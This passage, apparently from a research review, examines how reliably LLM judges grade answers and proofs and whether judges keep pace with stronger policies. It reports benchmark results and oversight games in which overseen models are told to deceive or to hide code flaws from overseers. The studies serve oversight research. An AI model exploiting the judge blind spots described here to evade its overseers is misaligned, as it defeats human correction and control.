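because each pair on which the judge changes its mind contains exactly one correct verdict. Skywork-Critic 70B scored 57.4% and changed its mind on 18.3% of pairs, so about 66.6% of its individual verdicts were right. GPT-4o's 50.9% likewise means that it was right more than half the time, unless it never changed its mind. The rule is reasonable for finding out whether a judge can reliably tell two answers apart. It understates how much a single verdict is worth.

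This scoring method also favours reward models. A reward model scores each answer separately, so its verdict doesn't change when the answers are swapped. Skywork's reward model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 64.3%, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that a small specialised grader can match a much more powerful model. But Claude probably lost points because some of its verdicts changed with the order, in which case its individual verdicts were right more often than the reward model's. On code, four of the five reward models they tested scored exactly 50%, which is chance for a reward model.

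### The handicap from judging one's own mistakes

GPT-4o was at a further disadvantage to the other judges because the pairs come from questions it had answered inconsistently, where it is least likely to know which answer is right. Tan and colleagues expected this and tested it by building a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's score fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, where it did best of the models they compared.

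These four numbers give a rough estimate of how much accuracy a model loses when it judges its own responses. Claude scored 7.7 points higher than GPT-4o on GPT-4o's pairs and 9.1 points lower on its own. Any difference in difficulty between the two sets should affect both judges equally and so cancel out. The two gaps then add up to the models' combined loss, 16.8 points, or about eight each if they lost equally. The estimate is crude, since the second set is smaller and contains proportionally more knowledge questions. But an extra eight points would put GPT-4o at about 65% on its own pairs, level with Claude.

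Whether to correct for this depends on how the score is used. The 56.6% figure understates how well GPT-4o judges other models' answers, but it may be about right for a model that grades itself during training, as Moonshot's K2 did. Such training compares answers to the same question, so the model learns mostly from questions on which its own results are mixed. The filter that made JudgeBench hard for GPT-4o selects similar questions.

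### What reasoning before the verdict adds

Even in the 2024 results, GPT-4o did better when it worked out its own answer before comparing the two answers it was judging. Models trained to reason at length gain much more from thinking first. Tan and colleagues ran o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at three levels of effort, and it scored 70.6%, 76.6% and 80.9%. Most of the gain came from logic puzzles, where the score rose from 69.4% to 89.8%, and from code, where it rose from 83.3% to 100%. On knowledge questions it rose only from 63.0% to 67.5%. A judge can find a mistake in a puzzle by working through it again, but thinking longer presumably won't correct a wrong fact about, say, contract law.

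Judges can also be trained to reason. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama models on 22,000 artificial pairs of answers, where the better answer in each pair was known. The judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and one version of the training rewarded it only if the verdict was right with the answers shown in either order. On JudgeBench, under the original scoring rule, the 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.6% to 60.0% and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 32.3% to 42.0%.

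Copying another model's reasoning did not have the same effect. Versions of the same Llama models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 46.0% and 30.5% on JudgeBench, slightly below the models they started from. But on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small differences in content, the larger imitator rose from 69.5% to 80.8%, close to J1's 82.7%. Whitehouse and colleagues scored RM-Bench with the answers in only one order. J1's 14-point lead over the imitator on JudgeBench may therefore come partly from giving the same verdict more often when the answers are swapped, which its training rewarded, and only partly from spotting errors better.

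The wording of the prompt also affects measured accuracy. Using the same JudgeBench pairs and the same rule, Whitehouse and colleagues measured DeepSeek-R1 at 68.9% and Tan and colleagues measured it at 73.1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, they measured 32.3% and 40.9%, respectively. A gap of a few points between judges tested in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### JudgeBench scores in 2026

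Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) made the widest recent comparison in *Reliability without Validity*, running 21 judges on JudgeBench and two older test sets in March and April 2026. They report accuracy on one verdict per pair, which makes their scores look higher than the original ones even if the judges haven't improved. In separate runs, they measured how often each judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Combining this rate with the accuracy gives an estimate of what most of the judges would have scored under the original rule.

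| Judge | Released | Accuracy, one verdict per pair | Pairs on which the verdict changes with the order | Estimated score, original rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 67.6% | 38.0% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 66.4% | 25.3% | 54% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 64.5% | 36.7% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75.1% | 18.1% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 81.7% | 14.6% | 74% |
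| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 10.5% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% | 2.0% | 95% |

The last column gives estimates from the formula above, which can be compared with published scores for two of the judges. Tan and colleagues measured GPT-4o-mini at 50.0%, close to its estimate, and Whitehouse and colleagues measured Llama 3.3 70B at 48.6%, about five points below its estimate.

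The estimates for the top two are probably a little high. Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that, like MCC, is 0 at chance and 1 when perfect. An accuracy of 96.4% on an evenly balanced choice between two answers would give a kappa of about 0.93, but Gemini's is 0.84. Gemini's ties would explain the gap if they were excluded from the accuracy figure but counted as errors in kappa. In that case, both estimates would fall to a little over 90%.

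That is still far from chance. The finding that strong judges can barely tell GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones is out of date, even for judges that don't reason at length, because Norman and colleagues switched off or sharply limited the models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison even. Reward models have improved as well. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (May 2025) gave 64.3% as the best reward model's score on JudgeBench, and in October 2026 Nandakishore measured Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, at 76.4%.

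Small judges that give a quick verdict have improved little. Qwen 3 8B, from 2025, has a lower estimated score than GPT-4o-mini. Asking the same question again is also a poor way to test a judge. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when nothing had changed (a test-retest reliability of 0.98) but reversed it on more than a third of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped.

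The high scores have two limitations. First, the questions have been public since 2024, so models released in 2026 may have seen some of them, with their answers, in training. Tan and colleagues suspected that this had happened with the maths and code items in RewardBench, an older test set, on which the best graders had reached 97%. Second, GPT-4o wrote the answers being judged. A 2026 judge that scores 95% is catching the mistakes of a model two years older, but a judge that supplies training rewards has to catch the mistakes of a current model.

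### Harder and newer tests

Some older test sets no longer separate judges well. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences from 2023, Norman and colleagues' 21 judges all agreed with those preferences 79% to 85% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth there by kappa but twentieth on JudgeBench, so agreement with people's preferences is weak evidence that a judge can recognise a correct answer. HelpSteer3-Preference calls RewardBench no longer relevant for the best reward models, partly because GPT-4 decided which answer was better for some RewardBench items.

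*RewardBench 2* (2025) is the intended replacement. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes it as having 1,865 cases covering factuality, maths, precise instructions, safety and staying on topic, plus a set of ties. Outside the ties, the judge has to pick the one good answer from four, so random guessing scores 25%. Nandakishore ran the same judges on all of these sets, leaving out the ties. His two Qwen judges could use at most 64 tokens per reply, which left almost no room to reason.

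| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 67.5% | 67.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 61.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 97.6% | 87.6% | 92.3% | 76.4% |

Within one model family, a judge four times the size scores nine points higher on RewardBench but less than half a point higher on JudgeBench. One pair of models is limited evidence, but the result suggests that a larger judge doesn't help much with subtle errors if it has to answer immediately. All three judges score lower on JudgeBench than on the other test sets that offer two answers.

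*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on 5,352 pairs of answers from stronger models of 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks are writing programs, repairing them and predicting the correct output for a test. The benchmark used its own tests to determine which answers were correct, but the judges could not run the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on JudgeBench's programming pairs, but every judge that Jiang and colleagues compared was substantially less accurate on CodeJudgeBench's. Reasoning helped again, and Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled beat specially trained judges of up to 70 billion parameters. For many judges, though, swapping the order of the two answers still changed accuracy a good deal.

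Jiang and colleagues also sorted the pairs into easy, medium and hard according to how many of the best judges got each one right. By their counts, 40% of the program-writing pairs were hard when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the code, 45% when Flash did and 53% when Pro, the strongest of the three, did. The share was 22% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about a third for the two later Claude 4 models. Within each model family, then, the same judges did worse on the work of more capable writers. The stronger models' pairs presumably come from harder problems, because the study, like that of Tan and colleagues, dropped problems that the writer always solved or always failed, and this may explain part of the difference.

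These tests are also easier than much real grading because one of the answers is guaranteed to be better. Judges have no such guarantee when rewards depend on accepting or rejecting single answers. Jiang and colleagues found that judges did better comparing two programs than scoring them one at a time. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested how well models detect defects in written reasoning, using a set called Hard2Verify. It used a balanced F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect judge. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5, and open-weight models scored from about 50 to 70.

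Opus and Gemini were the top two judges on JudgeBench, each right about 95% of the time. On Hard2Verify, Opus missed 37.5% of the defects, and 81.7% of the defects it reported were real. In training, missed defects do more harm than false reports. GPT-5.4 was mediocre on JudgeBench with its reasoning switched off, but led Hard2Verify by ten points with reasoning on. The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the change to reasoning alone, but a developer who picked a judge from the JudgeBench scores would have picked the wrong model for Hard2Verify.

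Larger models don't seem to be more accurate judges of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other programs. *AgentJudgeBench* covers 3,808 agent workflows in which later calls depend on earlier ones. On the hard workflows, all the judges scored between 77% and 82% accuracy without the ground truth, regardless of their size. Detailed rubrics improved agreement with the correct labels by up to 6.5 points, and showing the judge the ground truth sometimes lowered it. How good about 80% accuracy is depends on what share of the workflows were correct.

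## Must a judge be able to solve a problem to grade an answer to it?

GPT-4o did badly on JudgeBench partly because it could only sometimes answer the questions itself. If a judge can never grade answers to questions it can't solve, a judge weaker than the policy will fail on exactly the questions that only the policy can solve. Scalable oversight depends on judges being able, for at least some tasks, to grade answers to questions they can't solve.

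### Answers that are easy to check

Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly NP, however long the solutions take to find. Timetabling and Sudoku are other examples. Grading answers to such problems takes much less ability than producing them, and a short program usually does it better than a language model.

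How easy an answer is to check also depends on what it claims. A judge can confirm that a route through 50 towns is shorter than 2,000 km just by adding up the distances, but confirming that no shorter route exists can be as hard as finding the shortest one.

Whether a judge must solve the problem also depends on how much of the working the answer includes. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of questions with known answers, includes a logic puzzle about three people in a line, each with a favourite food, a nationality and a hobby. The garlic lover is on the far left. The Thai person is somewhere to the right of the person who does magic tricks. The Chinese person is between the cucumber lover and the person who does puzzles. The question asks for the Thai person's hobby, which is filmmaking. A judge that receives the full line-up can check it against the clues one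 at a time, but a judge that receives only the word "filmmaking" has to solve the puzzle.

A proof is easier to reject than to write, because one bad step invalidates it. A judge that spots a division by zero in step twelve can reject the proof without knowing how to prove the theorem. Saunders and colleagues similarly argued that confirming a bug is easier than finding it. Accepting a proof is harder, because every step has to hold. A judge that catches every error but also objects to 2% of sound steps will reject about a third of sound twenty-step proofs (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). A more lenient judge would reject fewer sound proofs but let more errors through.

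### Answers that leave the judge to do the work

Finding one bad step isn't enough to reject an answer when only the final result counts. Say a policy answers 204 to a competition question, and the judge finds a mistake in the sixth line of the working. That mistake would be enough to reject a proof, but here the reward depends on whether 204 is right, and a flawed argument can still reach the right number. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat this as a known tendency of language models. Unless the working is sound, the judge has to derive the answer itself or guess.

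A proof can also be wrong because of something it leaves out. Pandit and colleagues describe a proof in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and another in which Claude Sonnet 4 split the problem into cases and skipped one. Mathematicians caught both gaps, but an open-weight judge, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted both steps. To notice a missing case, a judge has to know which cases there are, and working them out is often a large part of solving the problem.

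### Two tests from 2024

White and colleagues tested whether a model that struggles with a question also struggles to grade answers to it. GPT-4 Turbo graded its own answers and Claude 3 Opus's without an answer key. The questions were logic puzzles like the one above and problems from three secondary-school maths competitions.

| Questions | Answers by | Actually right | Judge accepted | Judge's error rate |
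|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 12 | GPT-4 Turbo | 54.0% | 64.0% | 38.0% |
| AMC 12 | Claude 3 Opus | 56.0% | 42.9% | 38.8% |
| AIME | GPT-4 Turbo | 13.8% | 35.7% | 21.4% |
| AIME | Claude 3 Opus | 6.9% | 17.2% | 10.3% |
| SMC | GPT-4 Turbo | 70.6% | 58.8% | 35.3% |
| SMC | Claude 3 Opus | 58.8% | 52.9% | 29.4% |
| Logic puzzles | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0% | 68.0% | 42.0% |
| Logic puzzles | Claude 3 Opus | 34.0% | 52.0% | 46.0% |

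The AIME rows are arguably the worst, although they look best. Almost all the AIME answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have erred on only 13.8% and 6.9% of them, less often than GPT-4 Turbo did. On the logic puzzles, the figures imply that for every 100 of its own answers, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 36 of the 62 wrong ones, a false positive rate of about 58%, and rejected 6 of the 38 right ones.

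White and colleagues concluded that model judges were unsuitable for hard maths and logic, but called the experiment preliminary and said a better prompt might change the result. They made exceptions for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, and for judges that have the correct answer. The test was small, apparently 17 SMC questions and 29 AIME questions, judging from the percentages. They reported one error rate for all the questions together, so the results don't show whether GPT-4 Turbo judged better on the questions it could solve.

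*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examined the link between solving and judging more directly. Open models wrote solutions to maths problems, then judged pairs of solutions, deciding whether both, neither or only one was right. The best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 90% of the time on grade-school problems, 74% on multiple-choice algebra and 61% on competition maths. For each of the four strongest judges, the solving scores of the judge and the two models that wrote the solutions explained 85% to 93% of the variation in how well it judged.

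Most of that evidence concerns the writers, so it supports the idea that judging requires solving less strongly than it seems to. Because Stephan and colleagues fitted the model to one judge at a time, the judge's own solving score changed only between the three sets of problems. Judges recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both answers were right and did worst when both were wrong, so they looked better when grading strong writers, who are usually right. Qwen 2.5 72B solved the most problems, but the smaller Qwen 2.5 14B judged more accurately on all three sets.

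Stephan and colleagues also predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts from simple language features, such as sequences of parts of speech, and inferred that the judges largely ignored the reasoning. The prediction alone doesn't prove this, because style can reveal which model wrote an answer, and a careful judge would also side with the stronger model more often. Stronger evidence is that when the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong, the judges often picked the right answer less than 20% of the time. Stephan and colleagues advise having the judge answer the question itself and taking a majority vote of the three answers.

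### Grading whole proofs

Neither study included models trained to reason at length, and such training has since made judges much better at maths and logic. The models being graded now also write full proofs, which have no final answer to compare with a key.

Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answer 80 problems from recent mathematics contests. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked 42% of the steps wrong, counting any step that contained a mistake, lacked support or depended on an earlier mistake. The table gives the balanced accuracy of some of the 29 judges tested. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct items a judge accepts and the share of wrong items it rejects, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%.

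| Judge | Individual steps | Whole solutions | Naming the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1% | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 57.0% | 49.4% |

All six judges do better on whole solutions than on steps, because a single objection, even to the wrong step, is enough to reject a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far worse at naming the first wrong step than at rejecting flawed solutions, so it must have rejected many of them without locating the original error. This does little harm if the reward depends only on the verdict, but a critic that names the wrong step would mislead a human rater.

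The weaker judges failed by accepting most of the wrong steps. The averages that Pandit and colleagues report imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 22% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 56% and Llama 3.3 70B about 90%. The judges' ranking roughly matched their ability to solve hard maths problems, which the researchers take as a sign that judging may require some baseline solving ability.

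Pandit and colleagues also had the three writers judge their own solutions. On all but a few questions, each writer judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They draw the more hopeful inference that a judge may not need to be as strong as the policy. But this comparison sets a low bar, because a judge that accepts every step agrees with the experts on all the correct steps and so already matches the writer's score. Catching a few errors is then enough to beat that score, and even Claude Sonnet 4 did so.

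More reasoning can partly make up for a weaker judge. Raising gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort lifted its balanced F1 score on steps from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped, perhaps because each step has to be checked in light of the ones before it.

Skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee skill at grading answers. In *IMO-GradingBench*, a test in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), judges see only a problem and a proposed proof. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad matched the human grade only 50.2% of the time. That figure should be compared with how often people match each other, which is also well short of 100%. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded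 the same 48 proofs from 0 to 7 and gave the same grade 58% of the time. For research-level proofs in *IMProofBench* (2025), graders using a scale from 0 to 3 agreed exactly in 56.2% of comparisons, where random guessing would give 25%.

Ospanov and colleagues then compared models with the experts. To make the proofs for grading, the researchers planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing each error to lose a set number of marks. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point one. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Judges that saw only the problem and the proof reached 0.53 at best. Judges that also saw a correct solution and a marking scheme did better on average but stayed below 0.70, a threshold that education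 researchers use for automated scoring.

Even with the correct solution and the marking scheme, most of the judges that Ospanov and colleagues examined closely graded too generously. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, using a majority vote of 16 attempts, gave 1.4 points too many on average. The researchers then had each judge write a justification for every grade from 0 to 7 and repeatedly score how fair each justification looked, rechecking the promising and little-tested ones more often. Gemini's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63. This fits the idea that checking a proposed grade is easier than coming up with one, but the method works only when the judge has the correct solution.

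Some reports of proof grading are much more positive. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), an automatic grader's scores were highly consistent with those of experts who graded blind, on 30 of the hardest Olympiad-style problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* explains how a grader can get such results even if it grades individual proofs poorly. Its own automatic grader sees a correct solution and grading guidelines, and averaging over 30 problems smooths out its mistakes.

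Averaging can hide large errors in individual grades. Gemini 3 Pro Preview graded proofs 1.4 points too high on average, and its grades also varied by about 2.1 points in either direction around that bias. If those variations were independent, averaging over 30 proofs would reduce them to about 0.4 points, but the 1.4-point bias would remain. The judge would probably still rank two models correctly if it overgraded both equally. In training, however, it scores each proof separately, so the 2.1-point error would affect each reward in full.

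Research mathematics is even harder to grade. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes proofs that contain one false claim but whose later steps are all locally valid, so nothing looks wrong on the surface. The study relies on grades from the mathematicians who wrote the questions because no automatic grader could do the job. It may help to have a model rewrite a proof as separate modules and check them one at a time, as in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026). On *Hard2Verify*, this method and the baseline each found every known error in about the same number of proofs. On a set of research papers with known errors, the method beat the baseline.

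### What a reference answer changes

If judges struggle because they have to find the answer, the obvious remedy is to give it to them. *No Free Labels* tested this using human labels of whether model answers were correct. Some of the questions were about finance, such as how three ways of reporting a stake in another company differ. According to a summary, *Enterprise AI Analysis*, judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, but agreed much more closely with the human labels when given reference answers written by people.

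A reference helps only a judge that can use it. In Ospanov and colleagues' experiment, some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed with the experts more closely when they weren't given the correct solution and marking scheme. The researchers found that these models often couldn't follow the solution and made things up. A judge with a reference can also still accept junk. Lyu and colleagues' judges accepted a lone brace as an answer even when they were given the correct one.

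Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much such material matters by changing only what they showed the judge. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or not by a source document. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The document therefore made a difference of about 20 points, while the choice of judge made a difference of about two, even though Opus costs at least ten times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

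One of their examples shows why a better judge didn't help. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and a system answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't settle the question. The judge was shown only this answer three times and found nothing wrong with it. Once it could also read the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot. The answer is sensible and cautious when read alone, so no judge, however skilled, could find the mistake without the passages.

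The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the labels define an error as a conflict with a document whose contents the judge couldn't see or work out. It also doesn't carry over directly to maths, where the problem contains everything needed to work out the answer, so a strong enough judge can do without a reference.

Showing a judge more material can make its grading better or worse. For questions with a single correct answer, Kumar and colleagues found that the judge's balanced accuracy was 64.5% with no supporting material, 85.2% with the relevant background knowledge and 91.9% with the correct answer instead. But when the judge checked news summaries, showing it a good human-written summary along with the original article cut its balanced accuracy from 76.9% to 61.8%. It flagged 70% of the correct sentences as errors, up from 31%, apparently because it rejected true statements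 that the human summary left out.

A judge's own belief about the answer may do similar damage. When Kumar and colleagues withheld the background knowledge but showed the judge the question, it rejected 54% of correct answers. When it saw the answer without the question, it rejected 20%. They suggest that the question prompted the judge to think of its own answer and mark down anything that differed, but the two prompts also differed in wording, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is right, asking a weak judge to solve the problem first could make it reject a better policy's correct answers, although the same instruction helped GPT-4o on JudgeBench.

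Feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant material can make answers worse. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers to instructions with checkable requirements. The answers met 84% of the requirements at first, but only 70% after the models revised them using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions. Telling the models to revise without any feedback raised the figure from 84% to 87%, and giving them an exact list of the failures raised it to 90%. A deployed judge would normally see at least the user's request, but a judge that saw the request and not the requirements did almost as much harm.

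The study comes from a company, Hosho. Of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues wrote down in advance and tested, 32 met the bar they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. They kept these predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when they wrote them. The comparison of judges on the 1,100 claims is among the safer findings because it uses human labels directly and the document helped in all eleven groups of claims.

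### When a weaker judge is enough

A weaker judge can be enough when grading means comparing the answer with something the judge can see. This covers questions with a single known answer, claims about a document the judge can read, and answers that include what is needed to check them, such as a full line-up for the logic puzzle. The evidence is fairly direct for claims about documents, where the cheapest judge did about as well as the most expensive one. But every judge still misjudged about a fifth of the claims, and seeing the source hardly helped on summaries of long documents.

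Full proofs are harder to grade. A judge can reject a proof it couldn't have written, but the weaker judges in *Hard2Verify* missed most of the errors, and giving the judges a correct solution didn't bring any of them up to the experts' level. A somewhat weaker judge might still give useful rewards if it has plenty of time to reason, a marking scheme and a proof divided into short blocks. None of these studies tested this by training a policy with such a judge.

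When a judge sees only a final answer with unsound working, or a claim without its source, it has to supply the missing part itself. The 2024 experiments and *No Free Labels* suggest that judges do this badly when the question is too hard for them. A developer can use a few correct labels to help adjust for a judge's errors, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model being evaluated, no such correction can cut the number of correct labels needed by more than half. A developer who would need 1,000 expert labels to measure a new model's accuracy without a judge would still need at least 500 with this one.

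Weak judges are most dependable on tasks that a program can often check instead, which is where developers need them least. One way to give a weaker judge much more to check is to require the policy to submit the full line-up, quote the passage behind each claim or write its proof in a language that a proof checker can read.

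## Do judges gain as much as policies when models become more capable?

Judges have improved. The best judges of 2026 catch nearly all of GPT-4o's mistakes on JudgeBench, and OpenAI's larger critics missed fewer inserted bugs than its smaller ones. But in both cases the mistakes stayed the same while the graders got better. A developer who replaces both the judge and the policy with better models needs to know how much each increase in general ability improves the judge, and how much the same increase makes the policy's mistakes harder to find.

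### Rating both sides of a contest

At MIT, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the two rates separately. They set up games between an overseer, which tries to catch the other model out, and an overseen model, which tries to get past it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, which turns the difference between two ratings into a probability:

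P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((overseen model's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. One rated 100 points lower wins 36% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

Models played both roles, so each had two ratings per game. Engels and colleagues plotted these against the model's general rating, which they took from Chatbot Arena. They expected a sloping line with a flat stretch at each end. Below some general rating g₁, a model is too weak to play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above a higher rating g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows. Between the two plateaus,

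task rating = lowest task rating + slope × (general rating − g₁).

The first test used a simple counting game with a known best strategy. The models' results followed the pattern, though some weaker models deviated from it.

The slope is the number of task points a model gains for each point of general ability. Overseers and overseen models have separate slopes, and the difference between them determines whether a judge keeps pace. Suppose a developer always uses a judge that is the same distance behind the policy in general ability, and each generation adds 100 general points to both. If both slopes are 1, each model gains 100 task points and the judge wins as often as before. If the judge's slope is 0.5 and the policy's is 1, the judge gains 50 fewer task points than the policy per generation. A judge that starts out winning half the time would then win 43% of the time after one generation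 and 24% after four.

In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge that could not see the source text picked a winner. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' stayed flat. Results were similar on two other question sets, but on BoolQ both ratings were mostly flat. Each set had only 20 questions.

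This is encouraging for the use of judges, but the debaters' line is flat partly because of the debate format. When both debaters become more persuasive, their gains tend to cancel out, whereas a policy that gives its answers directly to a judge has no opponent to offset its gains.

The code-checking game, in which one model hid a flaw in a program and another had to notice it, showed the reverse pattern. The overseen models' ratings rose steeply with general ability, while the overseers' hardly rose. But a hidden flaw counted only if the altered program still passed its original tests, and weaker models' programs often didn't. Among the flaws that counted, those from more capable models were no more likely to escape notice. The steep slope therefore mostly reflects the ability to write working code, and is weak evidence that better models make mistakes that are harder to see.

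Overseers gained more than their opponents in both remaining games, the party game Mafia and a role-played war game.

### When nobody is trying to fool the judge

In these games, a model is told to deceive its overseer. A policy answering a maths question is not told to deceive anyone, but its mistakes may still get harder to find as it improves. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 models that each served as both policy and judge. The models had between 2 and 72 billion parameters, apart from GPT-4o, whose size is not public. They answered 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judged one another's answers without an answer key.

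As the policies got stronger, judges caught a substantially smaller share of their wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of their right ones. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent link between a question's difficulty and the share of wrong answers the judges caught. Difficulty mostly affected whether judges recognised right answers. The drop therefore doesn't seem to be explained by strong policies failing only on hard questions, where any judge would struggle. The stronger policies' mistakes themselves seem harder to spot, perhaps because the working around them is sounder.

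A judge's own problem-solving ability made little difference to how well it judged easy questions. On questions of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with ability, and on the hardest it improved only past a threshold. This pattern resembles the line with two plateaus in Engels and colleagues' games. A developer can therefore measure almost any rate of improvement for judges by choosing easier or harder questions.

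Weaker policies gained more from a judge than stronger ones. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, the performance gap between them shrank by 76%. For the strongest policies, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful than a 7-billion-parameter judge, because neither helped much.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) paired each small judge with each small policy on grade-school maths. Before training the policies against the judges, Wang measured how well each judge separated right answers from wrong ones. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. The smaller policy solved 33% of a set of test problems and the larger one 61%.

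| Judge | AUC on the 0.5B policy's answers | AUC on the 1.5B policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.677 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.697 |

Every judge did worse on the better policy's answers, but moving both models up a size still helped. The AUC rose from 0.844 (3B judge, 0.5B policy) to 0.873 (7B judge, 1.5B policy), even though the judge's size advantage shrank from about six times to about five. On these grade-school maths problems, then, judges gained more than policies. However, a 7B model can solve such problems easily, while a frontier policy works on problems that its judge may be unable to solve.

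Tests on software tasks also suggest that judges have to grow with policies. *SWE-Lego* (2026) trained judges to choose among a coding agent's attempts at fixing the same bug. Judges with 8 and 30 billion parameters did about equally well on an 8B agent's attempts. On a 32B agent's attempts, the larger judge was consistently better, and its lead widened when there were more attempts to choose from. The paper suggests that the larger agent's mistakes may be subtler.

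*Blind Spots* (2026) had models pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded at a command-line task. It measured how much of the gap between random and perfect picks each judge closed. If random picks succeed 40% of the time, perfect picks 80%, and a judge's picks 50%, the judge has closed a quarter of the gap. Small models closed 22% to 47% of it, and GLM-5.2, a much larger model, closed 52% to 74%. Giving the small models more attempts narrowed their disadvantage in solving the tasks, but they remained much worse at recognising which attempt had worked. This is an argument for developers to spend more on the judge than on the policy.

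Judges of all sizes scored about the same on the hard workflows in *AgentJudgeBench*. The paper calls this a structural ceiling that a more capable model can't overcome. But it made the workflows harder by making the user's request more ambiguous while leaving the correct sequence of actions unchanged. If a request has two reasonable readings, even a perfect judge can't know which one the answer key assumes. The ceiling may therefore come partly from information missing from the requests.

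### Overseeing one generation at a time

If a large gap makes oversight hard, developers could try to avoid one. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Google DeepMind's safety plan calls this bootstrapping. Engels and colleagues worked out when it should help. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the probabilities of success. When both slopes are 1, the result is

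P(all *n* steps succeed) = [1 + 10^((*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*) / 400)]^(−*n*),

where *G* is the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the final model, and *D* is the final model's lead over the first overseer in task rating.

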